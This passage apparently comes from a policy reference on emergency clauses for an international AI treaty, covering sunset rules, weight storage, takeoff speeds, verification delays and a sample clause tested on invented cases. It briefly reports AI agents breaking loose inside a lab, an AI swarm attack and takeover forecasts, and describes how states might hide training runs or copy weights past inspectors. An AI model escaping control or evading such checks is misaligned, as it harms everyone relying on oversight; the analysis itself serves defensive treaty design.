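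Most of these long-running emergencies support sanctions, and a president who let one lapse might have to release a hostile government's assets, so their length doesn't prove abuse. Goitein (2025) acknowledges in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Congress has largely gone along with this. But Congress could have written lasting sanctions into ordinary law, and the yearly notices don't force anyone to re-examine the danger. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump extended his energy emergency in January without further explanation.

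One emergency over Iran's oil industry technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because President Obama had renewed it early in the previous year and the next notice came too late. That notice continued the emergency as though it had never lapsed. An AI treaty should require that every power's expiry date be published and that a late renewal have no effect.

The main reform bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would end an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to extend it. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, but it never got a floor vote. The Cato Institute has proposed a 20-day limit, after which Congress would have to approve each yearly renewal. In November, *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urged Congress to begin enacting limits. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces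 his powers.

Treaty drafters have reason to settle the default before anyone holds the emergency power, because changing the default later may require the holder's consent.

### France's two-year emergency

France already had the safeguard that American reformers want when it declared a state of emergency in November 2015, after gunmen killed 130 people in and around Paris on the 13th. The emergency would have lapsed after twelve days unless parliament voted to extend it. The National Assembly approved a three-month extension by 551 votes to 6, and parliament then extended the emergency five more times, until 1 November 2017.

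The emergency let police search homes without a judge's warrant and let the interior minister confine people to their homes. Within weeks, officials had put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference in Paris, although the emergency concerned terrorism.

On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months. The French renewals responded to a real threat, but they also show how one new event can undo a planned ending. The formula leaves this out because it uses a fixed chance of renewal.

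Two days before the emergency ended, a new statute added milder versions of its main powers to ordinary law. Police now needed a judge's approval for searches, for example. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed the date and then, in July 2021, made the powers permanent.

People in France now live permanently with milder versions of powers that the government first took for twelve days, though a defender of the 2017 law could say that it added safeguards and made it politically possible to end the emergency. An AI treaty could forbid its parties from writing an emergency power into the ordinary rules until the emergency has been over for, say, six months, so that they could debate it when they were less frightened.

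### Powers that did expire

Some sunset clauses have worked. In February 2007 the Canadian House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two counter-terrorism powers from 2001, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning. Both lapsed, although parliament restored them in 2013. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended on schedule in March 2022, after two years.

In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, DC, under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control. Goitein notes that none of the 137 powers available in a national emergency covers the city's police. Congress didn't extend his control, and it lapsed in September.

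An expiry date can also force a compromise. In 2015 the law behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records was about to lapse, and its supporters had to accept an end to bulk collection to keep the rest of the law. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends sunsets of four to five years in crisis laws, partly because they prompt overdue debates. Congress put no end date on its 2001 authorisation of force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and presidents have relied on it ever since.

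No study appears to compare similar emergency powers with and without expiry dates. Such a study would be hard to do well, because legislators probably attach expiry dates to the powers they trust least. In the cases here, powers expired when someone other than their user had to renew them, but not when the user could renew them alone. The exception that should worry drafters most is France, where an independent parliament renewed the powers six times.

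A power may continue to operate after it lapses. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In April 2026, a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal both failed, so Congress extended the law to the end of the month (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). A second extension moved the expiry date to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Section 702 then lapsed for the first time since 2008.

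Collection under Section 702 continued because a court had already certified it until March 2027, and the certification remains valid after the statute expires (EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026)). A similar gap in an AI agreement would let a state start a long training run on the last day of an override and finish it months later. The clause should therefore end the right to start the activity and also require any activity already under way to stop on the expiry date.

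In November the heads of the US intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore Section 702. Lawmakers were considering adding it to the yearly defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress could likewise renew the Defense Production Act, which expires on 11 December, through a funding bill. A legislator who opposes either power would then have to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Each renewal of an AI emergency power should therefore have a separate vote.

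### The model that outlasts the permission

A state that trains a model under an override still has the model after the override expires, whereas inspectors leave when an inspection power expires. That model may have been what the state wanted all along. Drafters have at least four possible remedies, each with a serious weakness.

One option is *sealed storage of the weights*. The state would encrypt them and split the key between itself, its rival and the neutral panel, so that none of them could open the file without the other two. It would be hard to prove that no other copy exists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it out of the building in about 27 minutes.

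Sealing the file at the end therefore proves little unless inspectors have controlled the site since before training began. They could, for example, limit the outgoing connection to one megabit per second, so that copying the file would take about six months. The connection could still carry some 20,000 words of text a second, so the state could use the model in the meantime. Guards would also have to search people for drives. A government in an emergency would hate having foreign inspectors in its best laboratory, but it could accept them as a condition of the override.

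The clause could instead ban *deployment after expiry*, including use inside the government or the company that trained the model. Such a ban is hard to check because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the same trillion-parameter model compressed to one byte per parameter. The state could also use the model before expiry to write training data for a smaller one that stays under the compute limit. Inspectors who logged the model's output might notice this.

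*Destruction under supervision* has a good record with physical weapons. International inspectors verified the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023. But unlike a shell, a model's weights may exist in several places. Destroying them also leaves the state with the code, the data and its engineers' experience, so it could repeat the training run. The audit may need the model as evidence, in which case a sealed copy would have to be kept until the audit is over. If the state still believes its rival is cheating, it may refuse to destroy anything.

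*Equal access for the other parties* reduces what a party can gain by declaring an emergency. In the earlier example of a biased declarer, the president gained 30 from a head start and acted on any alarm more than 10 percent likely to be real. If sharing the AI model halved that gain, her threshold would rise to 25 percent. But sharing a dangerous model puts it in more hands. If her accusation was true, sharing would also reward the party that cheated, perhaps with a better model than its secret project could have built. Letting the others use the model on a jointly guarded server is safer than giving them copies, though it still gives them some of its abilities.

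The best combination is probably inspectors on site from the first day, followed by sealed storage, but it still depends on nobody having smuggled out a copy of the model. An override should therefore be limited in total computing operations as well as in days, so that even a stolen model is no larger than the emergency required. A state should also have to explain why it can't meet the danger with measures that leave no model behind, such as cutting off the suspected project's supply of chips.

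### Declaring the same emergency again

A thirty-day limit such as MIRI's achieves little if the same official can reissue the order on the thirty-first day. American presidents have done something close to this with export controls. The Brennan Center lists six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", which presidents declared because the export law kept expiring.

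The last of the six emergencies is still in effect. Congress passed a new export law in 2018, but the White House (2025) renewed the emergency because some sanctions still depended on it. This practice was benign, and Congress often wanted the controls to continue. But the same method would work just as well for a government that wanted to keep training AI models.

The first remedy is a waiting period after a power expires. If a 30-day override had to be followed by 90 days without one, a state that re-declared at every opportunity would still spend about three months a year outside the limit, but not the whole year. A waiting period can also prevent a state from using the override when a second, unrelated danger appears, so it needs an exception for a new event that meets the trigger on its own.

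The declaring body could also demand *new evidence for each renewal*. Fresh readings of the same indicators should be enough, since requiring more would be unfair to a state facing a danger that hasn't changed, such as a secret data centre that is still running and closed to inspectors. In the example, the president would have to show that the undeclared site was drawing power this month and couldn't rely on last month's photographs.

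*A cap on total days* is the hardest limit to evade. A treaty might allow each state 60 days of override in any two years, counted by the power used, whatever the state calls the emergency. The president would then gain no extra days by accusing a second data centre when her first accusation expired, or by adding a new purpose, as the European Union did when it extended its defence clause to energy. South Africa's constitution also makes later extensions harder, requiring a simple majority for the first extension of an emergency and 60 percent for each one after that.

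A genuine emergency could outlast any cap on emergency powers. The state using them would then have to persuade the other parties to amend the treaty, or give notice and leave. That is harsh, and a frightened government might break the limit instead. But emergency powers exist because ordinary decisions are too slow, and 60 days should be enough time for the parties to make an ordinary decision.

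The cap on inspections can be looser, since an extra month does little harm. It should apply to each site separately, or a cheat could use up the inspectors' days at an empty warehouse while training continued elsewhere.

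## When an AI emergency moves faster than verification

A declaring body could rule too late even with good indicators, honest evidence and a firm expiry date. Drafters should therefore compare how long each step required by the clause takes with how quickly the danger could develop.

A fast takeoff is the hardest case because AI capability would rise within days to months. People have usually measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, but Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both terms imprecise. She prefers to ask how many years of progress, at the previous, human-driven pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in one calendar year. A crisis clause only needs to compare the time a dangerous step takes with the time inspectors need to check it.

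### How fast AI is improving

The main argument for a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of this process. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

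The best evidence on pace is an assessment METR published in November, after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speedup is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

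If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the current boost to labour at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

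If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though limited computing power for experiments and diminishing returns could both slow it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of the acceleration that METR's figures imply below 4 percent. After an error that large, their new forecast could also be wrong, this time by overestimating the pace of progress.

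The case for a slower takeoff is that some research skills are hard to train. Telling whether a better test score means a better product, for instance, takes judgment and real-world trials. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI acquires this judgment much more slowly, which moves the predicted date at which AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

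Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical still, arguing that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict "speed limits" on its progress. AI Futures Project's *ai as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes both theses, among others. Slow spread through the economy would not make a crisis clause much safer, because a government could use a dangerous model long before most businesses did.

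The pace of research would make a poor trigger. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimates range from well below twice the earlier rate to well above it, so even 11 weeks of privileged access did not settle the disagreement.

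### What a delay buys

In November, Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

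*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these steps would achieve. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) does the same for a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late, while research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
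| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |
| A 15 percent cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

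The six-week delay achieves so little because researchers keep working while the training run is on hold. A waiting period has a similar weakness because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. A crisis clause that froze only training runs would therefore gain inspectors very little time. An emergency freeze on a laboratory should also stop its staff from using advanced models for capability research, with an exception for safety and security work like the one in Anthropic's experiment.

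### Threats and checks on the same clock

The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and 5 days to clarify it. If the Council then calls for an inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Assuming the first two deadlines run from the complaint, the process takes up to six days plus however long the Council deliberates. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. Scher and colleagues chose five because digital developments can spread quickly, and they concede that even five may be too long. A government could apparently skip the complaint and request an inspection at once, so the only delays would be the Council's decision and the 24 hours allowed for admitting inspectors.

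At the chip speeds the draft assumes, a secret project would reach the training limit in this many days:

days ≈ 11,500 / number of H100 chips

With 1,900 chips, the run would reach the limit in the six days that the complaint process takes. With 11,500 chips, it would reach it in a day, so even an inspection ordered immediately would be too late.

| Threat | How fast it could develop | Check | How long the check takes | Fast enough? |
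|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Under half an hour to copy a large model over a fast connection | Network logs, then a comparison of the weights | Hours to months | No |
| Secret training run on 1,000 H100s | 12 days to the limit | Complaint, then inspection | 6 days, plus the Council's decision | Only if somebody notices in the first few days |
| Secret training run on 10,000 H100s | 28 hours to the limit | Complaint, then inspection | 6 days, plus the Council's decision | No |
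| New frontier data centre | 4 to 12 months to build | Satellite photographs, then inspection | Days to weeks | Yes, if somebody is watching |
| Self-improvement inside a laboratory | Months on current forecasts, perhaps weeks at the fastest | Outside evaluators with access | 11 weeks for METR's assessment | Not in the fastest cases |

The time for each check is counted from when somebody becomes suspicious, and it can take much longer for anyone to become suspicious than to do the check. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but that the public didn't learn how bad the episode was until August.

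The last row depends on the pace of research. If a laboratory is progressing at twice its old rate, it makes as much progress during an 11-week assessment as it used to make in 22 weeks, and the evaluators' findings describe models it has already improved on. Anthropic invited METR in, but a laboratory that wanted to hide its progress could make the work much slower.

### Acting first and proving later

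A *two-stage trigger* lets officials act on weak evidence, provided the action is mild and brief. In the first stage, a single indicator might allow a provisional measure for seven days. The measure then lapses unless the declaring body finds enough evidence for the second stage, which can permit longer or stronger measures.

In the example of the two countries, an unexplained power draw at the undeclared site would be enough to send inspectors the next day, but the president would still have to wait for the second stage before her own laboratories could restart. The inspectors would arrive more than a week before a run on 1,000 chips finished, but slightly too late to catch one on 11,500.

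A laboratory that is evading the treaty won't obey an order to freeze its training, so the first stage has to include measures that work without its cooperation. Under the MIRI draft, officials can watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before inspectors enter. These checks might stop someone from driving away with the chips, but they couldn't stop a training run or keep anyone from sending the model out over a cable.

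For declared laboratories, a provisional freeze would work better but cause more disruption. An indicator that gives a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet weeks, like the one in the earlier example, would give two to three false alarms a year. If each led to a seven-day freeze, a laboratory would lose about 18 days a year. This might be acceptable for one site, but a clause that froze every laboratory in a country on each alarm would soon have few supporters. As with any renewal, each further freeze should require new readings of the indicator.

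### Preparing before the crisis

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing, at the facility, before it starts. Because they would already be on site, they would not need six days to get in, and they would know within hours if a declared site departed from its plan.

The same preparation would help with self-improvement. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, 64 percent goes to capability research and 19 percent to serving customers. An auditor who had checked those shares for a year could recognise a sudden jump, while one who arrived during the crisis would first have to establish what was normal. The disclosures would need to be nearly continuous, because a monthly report could miss a 28-hour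 run.

Some people who aren't calling for an immediate pause also support preparing early. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, lists measuring AI progress, research automation and the use of computing power as part of the groundwork.

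None of this monitoring would reveal an undeclared site. Its main benefit against secret projects is that a thorough register of chips and declared facilities leaves them fewer places to get equipment.

The parties can also save time with *pre-agreed responses* to each kind of alarm. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a state that discovers a training run above the limit in its territory must halt and report it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Nobody has to negotiate the halt. A pre-agreed response may not fit an emergency that nobody foresaw, so it should cover only the first few days.

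### Automatic triggers

Stock exchanges go further and halt trading without anyone having to decide. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, a *circuit breaker* stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall causes a second halt, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and trading resumed each time.

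This rule is workable because everyone can see the index, the exchanges control the switch, and the first halts end automatically, without anyone being accused. A declared data centre could have a similar rule. If a training run used more computation than its operator had registered, the chips could stop for 48 hours while inspectors found out why.

A badly chosen threshold can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. They closed the markets on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. One common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. A laboratory approaching an automatic limit could likewise hurry to finish its run, so the meter should measure the rate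 of computation as well as the total.

A nuclear false alarm shows the danger of making stronger responses automatic. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American missile-warning centre in Colorado showed a huge Soviet attack because test data had entered the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

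On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

In both cases, somebody had a few minutes to check the alarm against other evidence, and neither country had connected its warning computers directly to its missiles. The steps taken quickly in 1979 were easy to reverse, but they still worried the Soviet Union, whose leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter within days. An automatic halt in an AI agreement should therefore come with immediate notice to the other parties of what triggered it, so that they don't mistake the halt for preparation for an attack.

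### Why a halt can need less proof than an override

The main reason to require less evidence for a halt than for an override is that a mistaken halt is easier to undo. The laboratory can usually resume and make up the lost time, whereas after a mistaken override the state still has the model and its rivals may already have restarted too.

In the earlier model of the declaring body, an impartial declarer allowed an override only when the alarm was more than 40 percent likely to be real. Suppose that a needless seven-day halt costs 2, where a needless override cost 40. Suppose also that a halt in a real emergency saves 30 rather than 60, because it may only postpone the danger. The threshold is then:

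2 / (2 + 30) ≈ 6%

About 15 percent of the alarms from the single indicator described earlier were real. That rate would be high enough to justify a halt but far too low to justify an override.

One objection is that a halt can hand a rival the lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A seven-day halt would use up about 2 to 4 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead, and the 18 days of false alarms in the earlier calculation would use up 5 to 10 percent each year.

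Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That holds only for the progress China owes to American models. A clause could instead freeze comparable projects in both countries at once, but a government that was behind could then stage an incident at home to stop the country that was ahead.

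Another objection is that a halt may be harder to undo than it looks. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" from which it would be difficult to restart. This worry is reasonable for a long, general pause, but much less so for a week-long halt at one site. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay and waiting period, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

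The asymmetry also doesn't justify every way of stopping a project. Bombing a data centre may kill people and start a war, and neither can be undone. The standard of proof should therefore depend on whether the parties can reverse an action, not on whether it stops or permits training. Sealing a room of chips for a week needs little evidence, but a strike needs at least as much as an override.

### If no trigger is fast enough

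Some people doubt that any of these remedies would work in the fastest scenarios. If a laboratory could go from ordinary progress to an uncontrollable system within weeks, the evidence needed to convince a rival government might arrive only after the system existed. A provisional halt would then have to start so early, and on such weak evidence, that it would amount to a permanent one.

People who expect an emergency like this mostly want to stop before it begins. Lifland thinks disputes over which models to block are probably unavoidable because no one can yet measure the risk well. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according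 to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

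Amodei disagrees because he thinks companies can build AI safely, its benefits are great, and a pause could let authoritarian states build it first. No crisis clause can settle this disagreement, which is about whether to pause at all.

The drafters of a pause can give verification more time by setting the computation limit well below the level they consider dangerous. Scher and colleagues do this, and want their agreement in force before any AI can automate AI research. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the computation the limit allows. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would pass the limit in 28 hours but would need about 115 days to train the dangerous model. Inspectors who needed six days would be quick enough, provided somebody noticed the site in the first few months.

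The margin shrinks as training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the 115 days fall to about 38 after one year, 13 after two and 4 after three, when the complaint process would again be too slow. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or prevent most of that improvement. A low limit also can't stop a thief from copying a dangerous model that already exists.

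## A sample clause tested on three cases

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements but does not specify what should trigger a response once somebody detects a violation. The clause below specifies a trigger for one kind of emergency, a secret training project. It was written for this reference, and no government has proposed it. It assumes the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft and the panel described earlier, on which only the five neutral members vote.

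1. *Indicators.* The chip indicator holds when inspectors' counts or trade records show that chips equal to at least 17 H100s are missing. The power indicator holds when an undeclared site draws at least 10 megawatts, or has the cooling to do so, and nobody has shown what the power is for. The evidence for the two indicators must come from different sources.
2. *Provisional measure.* If either indicator holds, the technical director may send inspectors to the suspected site, freeze training at declared sites linked to it and stop chip deliveries. These measures end after 7 days, and the same facts can't justify them twice.
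3. *Declaration.* If both indicators hold for the same project, the panel may declare an emergency for 30 days. Three votes permit wider inspections. An override needs four votes, at least 10,000 missing chips, and a majority of member governments within 3 days. Inspectors must also have reported, or the suspected state must have kept them out for 5 days. The accuser and the accused don't vote. The panel publishes its reasons, including why a milder measure wouldn't work, and any dissents.
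4. *Renewal.* Each further 30 days needs the same votes and new readings of both indicators. In any two years, a state may use an override for at most 60 days, and a site may face emergency inspections for at most 90.
5. *Models.* An override raises the training limits tenfold for one project at one declared site, which inspectors control from before the run starts. On the last day, all training and use of the model stop. The weights go into sealed storage, with the key split between the state, another party and the panel.
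6. *Audit.* On the day it asks for an override, the accuser hands over a sealed copy of its evidence and a deposit of chips. Auditors from outside the panel see everything and report within 90 days of the end of the emergency. If the alarm was false, the accuser loses the deposit. If it knew the alarm was false, it also can't request an override for five years.
7. *No other route.* No security exception applies to the training limit, and no emergency suspends inspections.

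### Where the numbers come from

| Number | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 17 missing chips | The MIRI draft allows 16 H100s together outside monitored sites | The draft |
| 10 megawatts | Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about this size | One published analysis |
| 10,000 chips for an override | They could reach 100 times the limit in about 115 days, while 1,000 would need over three years | Calculated, but the danger level is a guess |
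| 3 or 4 votes out of 5 | Four votes let through far fewer false alarms | Calculated from a guess about the members' accuracy |
| 5 days to admit inspectors | The MIRI draft gives a state 5 days to clarify a concern | The draft |
| 7-day provisional measure | The panel gets about two days to rule after a refusal | Guess |
| 3 days for governments | Diplomats need time to consult their capitals | Guess |
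| 30-day term | A site with 5,000 H100s could finish the permitted run in about 23 days | Calculated, but the site's size is a guess |
| 60 days of override | The state gets one run and about a month to use the model | Guess |
| 90 days of inspections | Extra inspections do less harm than extra training | Guess |
| Tenfold limit | The new model stays at a tenth of the level assumed to be dangerous | Guess |
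| 90-day audit | The officials responsible will probably still be in office | Guess |
| 5-year ban | It outlasts one American presidential term | Guess |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every sampled site above that size and missed every one below it. The tenfold rule would allow 10²⁵ FLOP for a new model and 10²⁴ FLOP for further training of an existing model, which the MIRI draft limits to 10²³ FLOP.

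The research group Epoch AI estimates that developers have little reason to train a model for longer than about nine months, so 60 days is much shorter than the longest worthwhile run. A state could make up for the shorter time by using more chips, so the clause also limits computation.

Better research wouldn't settle all the guesses. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

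### A real training run outside the agreement

Suppose a country that never signed the agreement has spent two years collecting 12,000 H100s. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes a similar government operation, in which China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group to help companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The campaign had lasted at least two years when it became public in November, according to *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026). Both accounts rely on the same New York Times article, so the panel would have to treat them as one source.

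It could look for another in trade records. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

The 12,000 chips would draw about 16 megawatts at the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The discovery dates below are invented.

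| Day | What happens | Outsider's training, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outsider starts training, and nobody notices | 1 |
| 20 | Analysts see cooling towers beside a building that looks too small to need them | 21 |
| 21 | The director requests access and stops chip deliveries; the outsider refuses | 22 |
| 24 | Customs investigators trace 12,000 missing chips to the site's owner | 25 |
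| 27 | Four panel members approve an override | 28 |
| 30 | Member governments agree, and the override starts | 31 |
| 89 | After one renewal, the override reaches its 60-day cap | 93 |
| 96 | The outsider reaches the level assumed to be dangerous | 100 |

Ten days after the sighting, a member may legally train a defensive model, and every government has published findings that could support sanctions. But the clause doesn't stop the outsider. The outsider's model passed the size of the permitted model on day 10, and the override ends a week before the outsider's model becomes dangerous. The members would have to use the override's 60 days to stop the project by other means or to change the treaty.

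An honest government would do better here with a self-judging clause, because it could start training on day 20 with no ceiling. But doing so would also start a race with no end date.

The clause would miss some projects entirely. A site with 8,000 H100s is too small to justify an override, but it could still reach the dangerous level, 100 times the limit, in 144 days. The chip evidence could also take months to find instead of four days. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out well-hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and a site at the top of that range could reach the dangerous level in less than 12 days.

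There are probably enough untraced chips for this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives an AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes another estimate from the project, that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could secure 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

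The outsider could also spread its chips over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that such a network would be hard to find with inspections and aerial images. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says that one would be highly unlikely to stay hidden from several detection methods used together. One of those methods is to inspect a site and trace its connections to the others, but an outsider wouldn't allow the inspection.

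### An invented training run

In the second case, the president accuses the same outsider, but the story is false.

On *day 1* she publishes a satellite photograph of a windowless building with heavy cooling equipment. The building is really a bitcoin mine drawing 20 megawatts. Under a self-judging clause, her laboratories would restart that afternoon, with no limit on the size or length of the run. Under the sample clause, the photograph could satisfy the power indicator. Such buildings are easy to find, as the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much.

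On day 2 the director asks for access and the outsider refuses. The refusal proves little, because the outsider never agreed to inspections and may want to keep foreigners out of all its industrial sites. The provisional measure doesn't permit training, so it gives the president nothing she wants.

Her laboratories might start early anyway. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to find that rhythm with a meter the operator doesn't control. In simulations, the method detected at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

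Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm would set it off. An alarm should therefore lead only to an on-site inspection. Verification tools in general aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) by David (in Somerville), so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down. That would at least make a restart easier to notice.

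On *day 4* the president submits customs papers for 12,000 missing chips. Over the next two days, the panel's staff compare the serial numbers with the register and find that 9,000 of the chips were in her own country's data centres at the last count. They also learn that her intelligence agency supplied both the photograph and the customs papers. On *day 7* the panel rejects the request and the provisional measure lapses. She can still break the treaty, but other governments now have a published explanation of why her case failed.

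A more careful liar might succeed. She could hide 10,000 of her own chips a year ahead, worth about $310 million at 2025 prices, and plant false shipping records in two foreign ports. If four panel members and a majority of governments believed her, she could train only one model of limited size, in a building that foreign inspectors controlled, and would have at most 60 days to train and use it. She would also risk her deposit. These limits and the risk reduce what she gains by lying, unless somebody smuggles out a copy of the model.

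### A minor incident that an enforcer stretches

In the third case, inspectors find on day 1 that 40 chips are missing from a declared data centre that holds 100,000. This meets the chip indicator, so the technical director sends a larger team and freezes training at the site. On day 3 the team finds all 40 chips in a repair depot, under old serial numbers.

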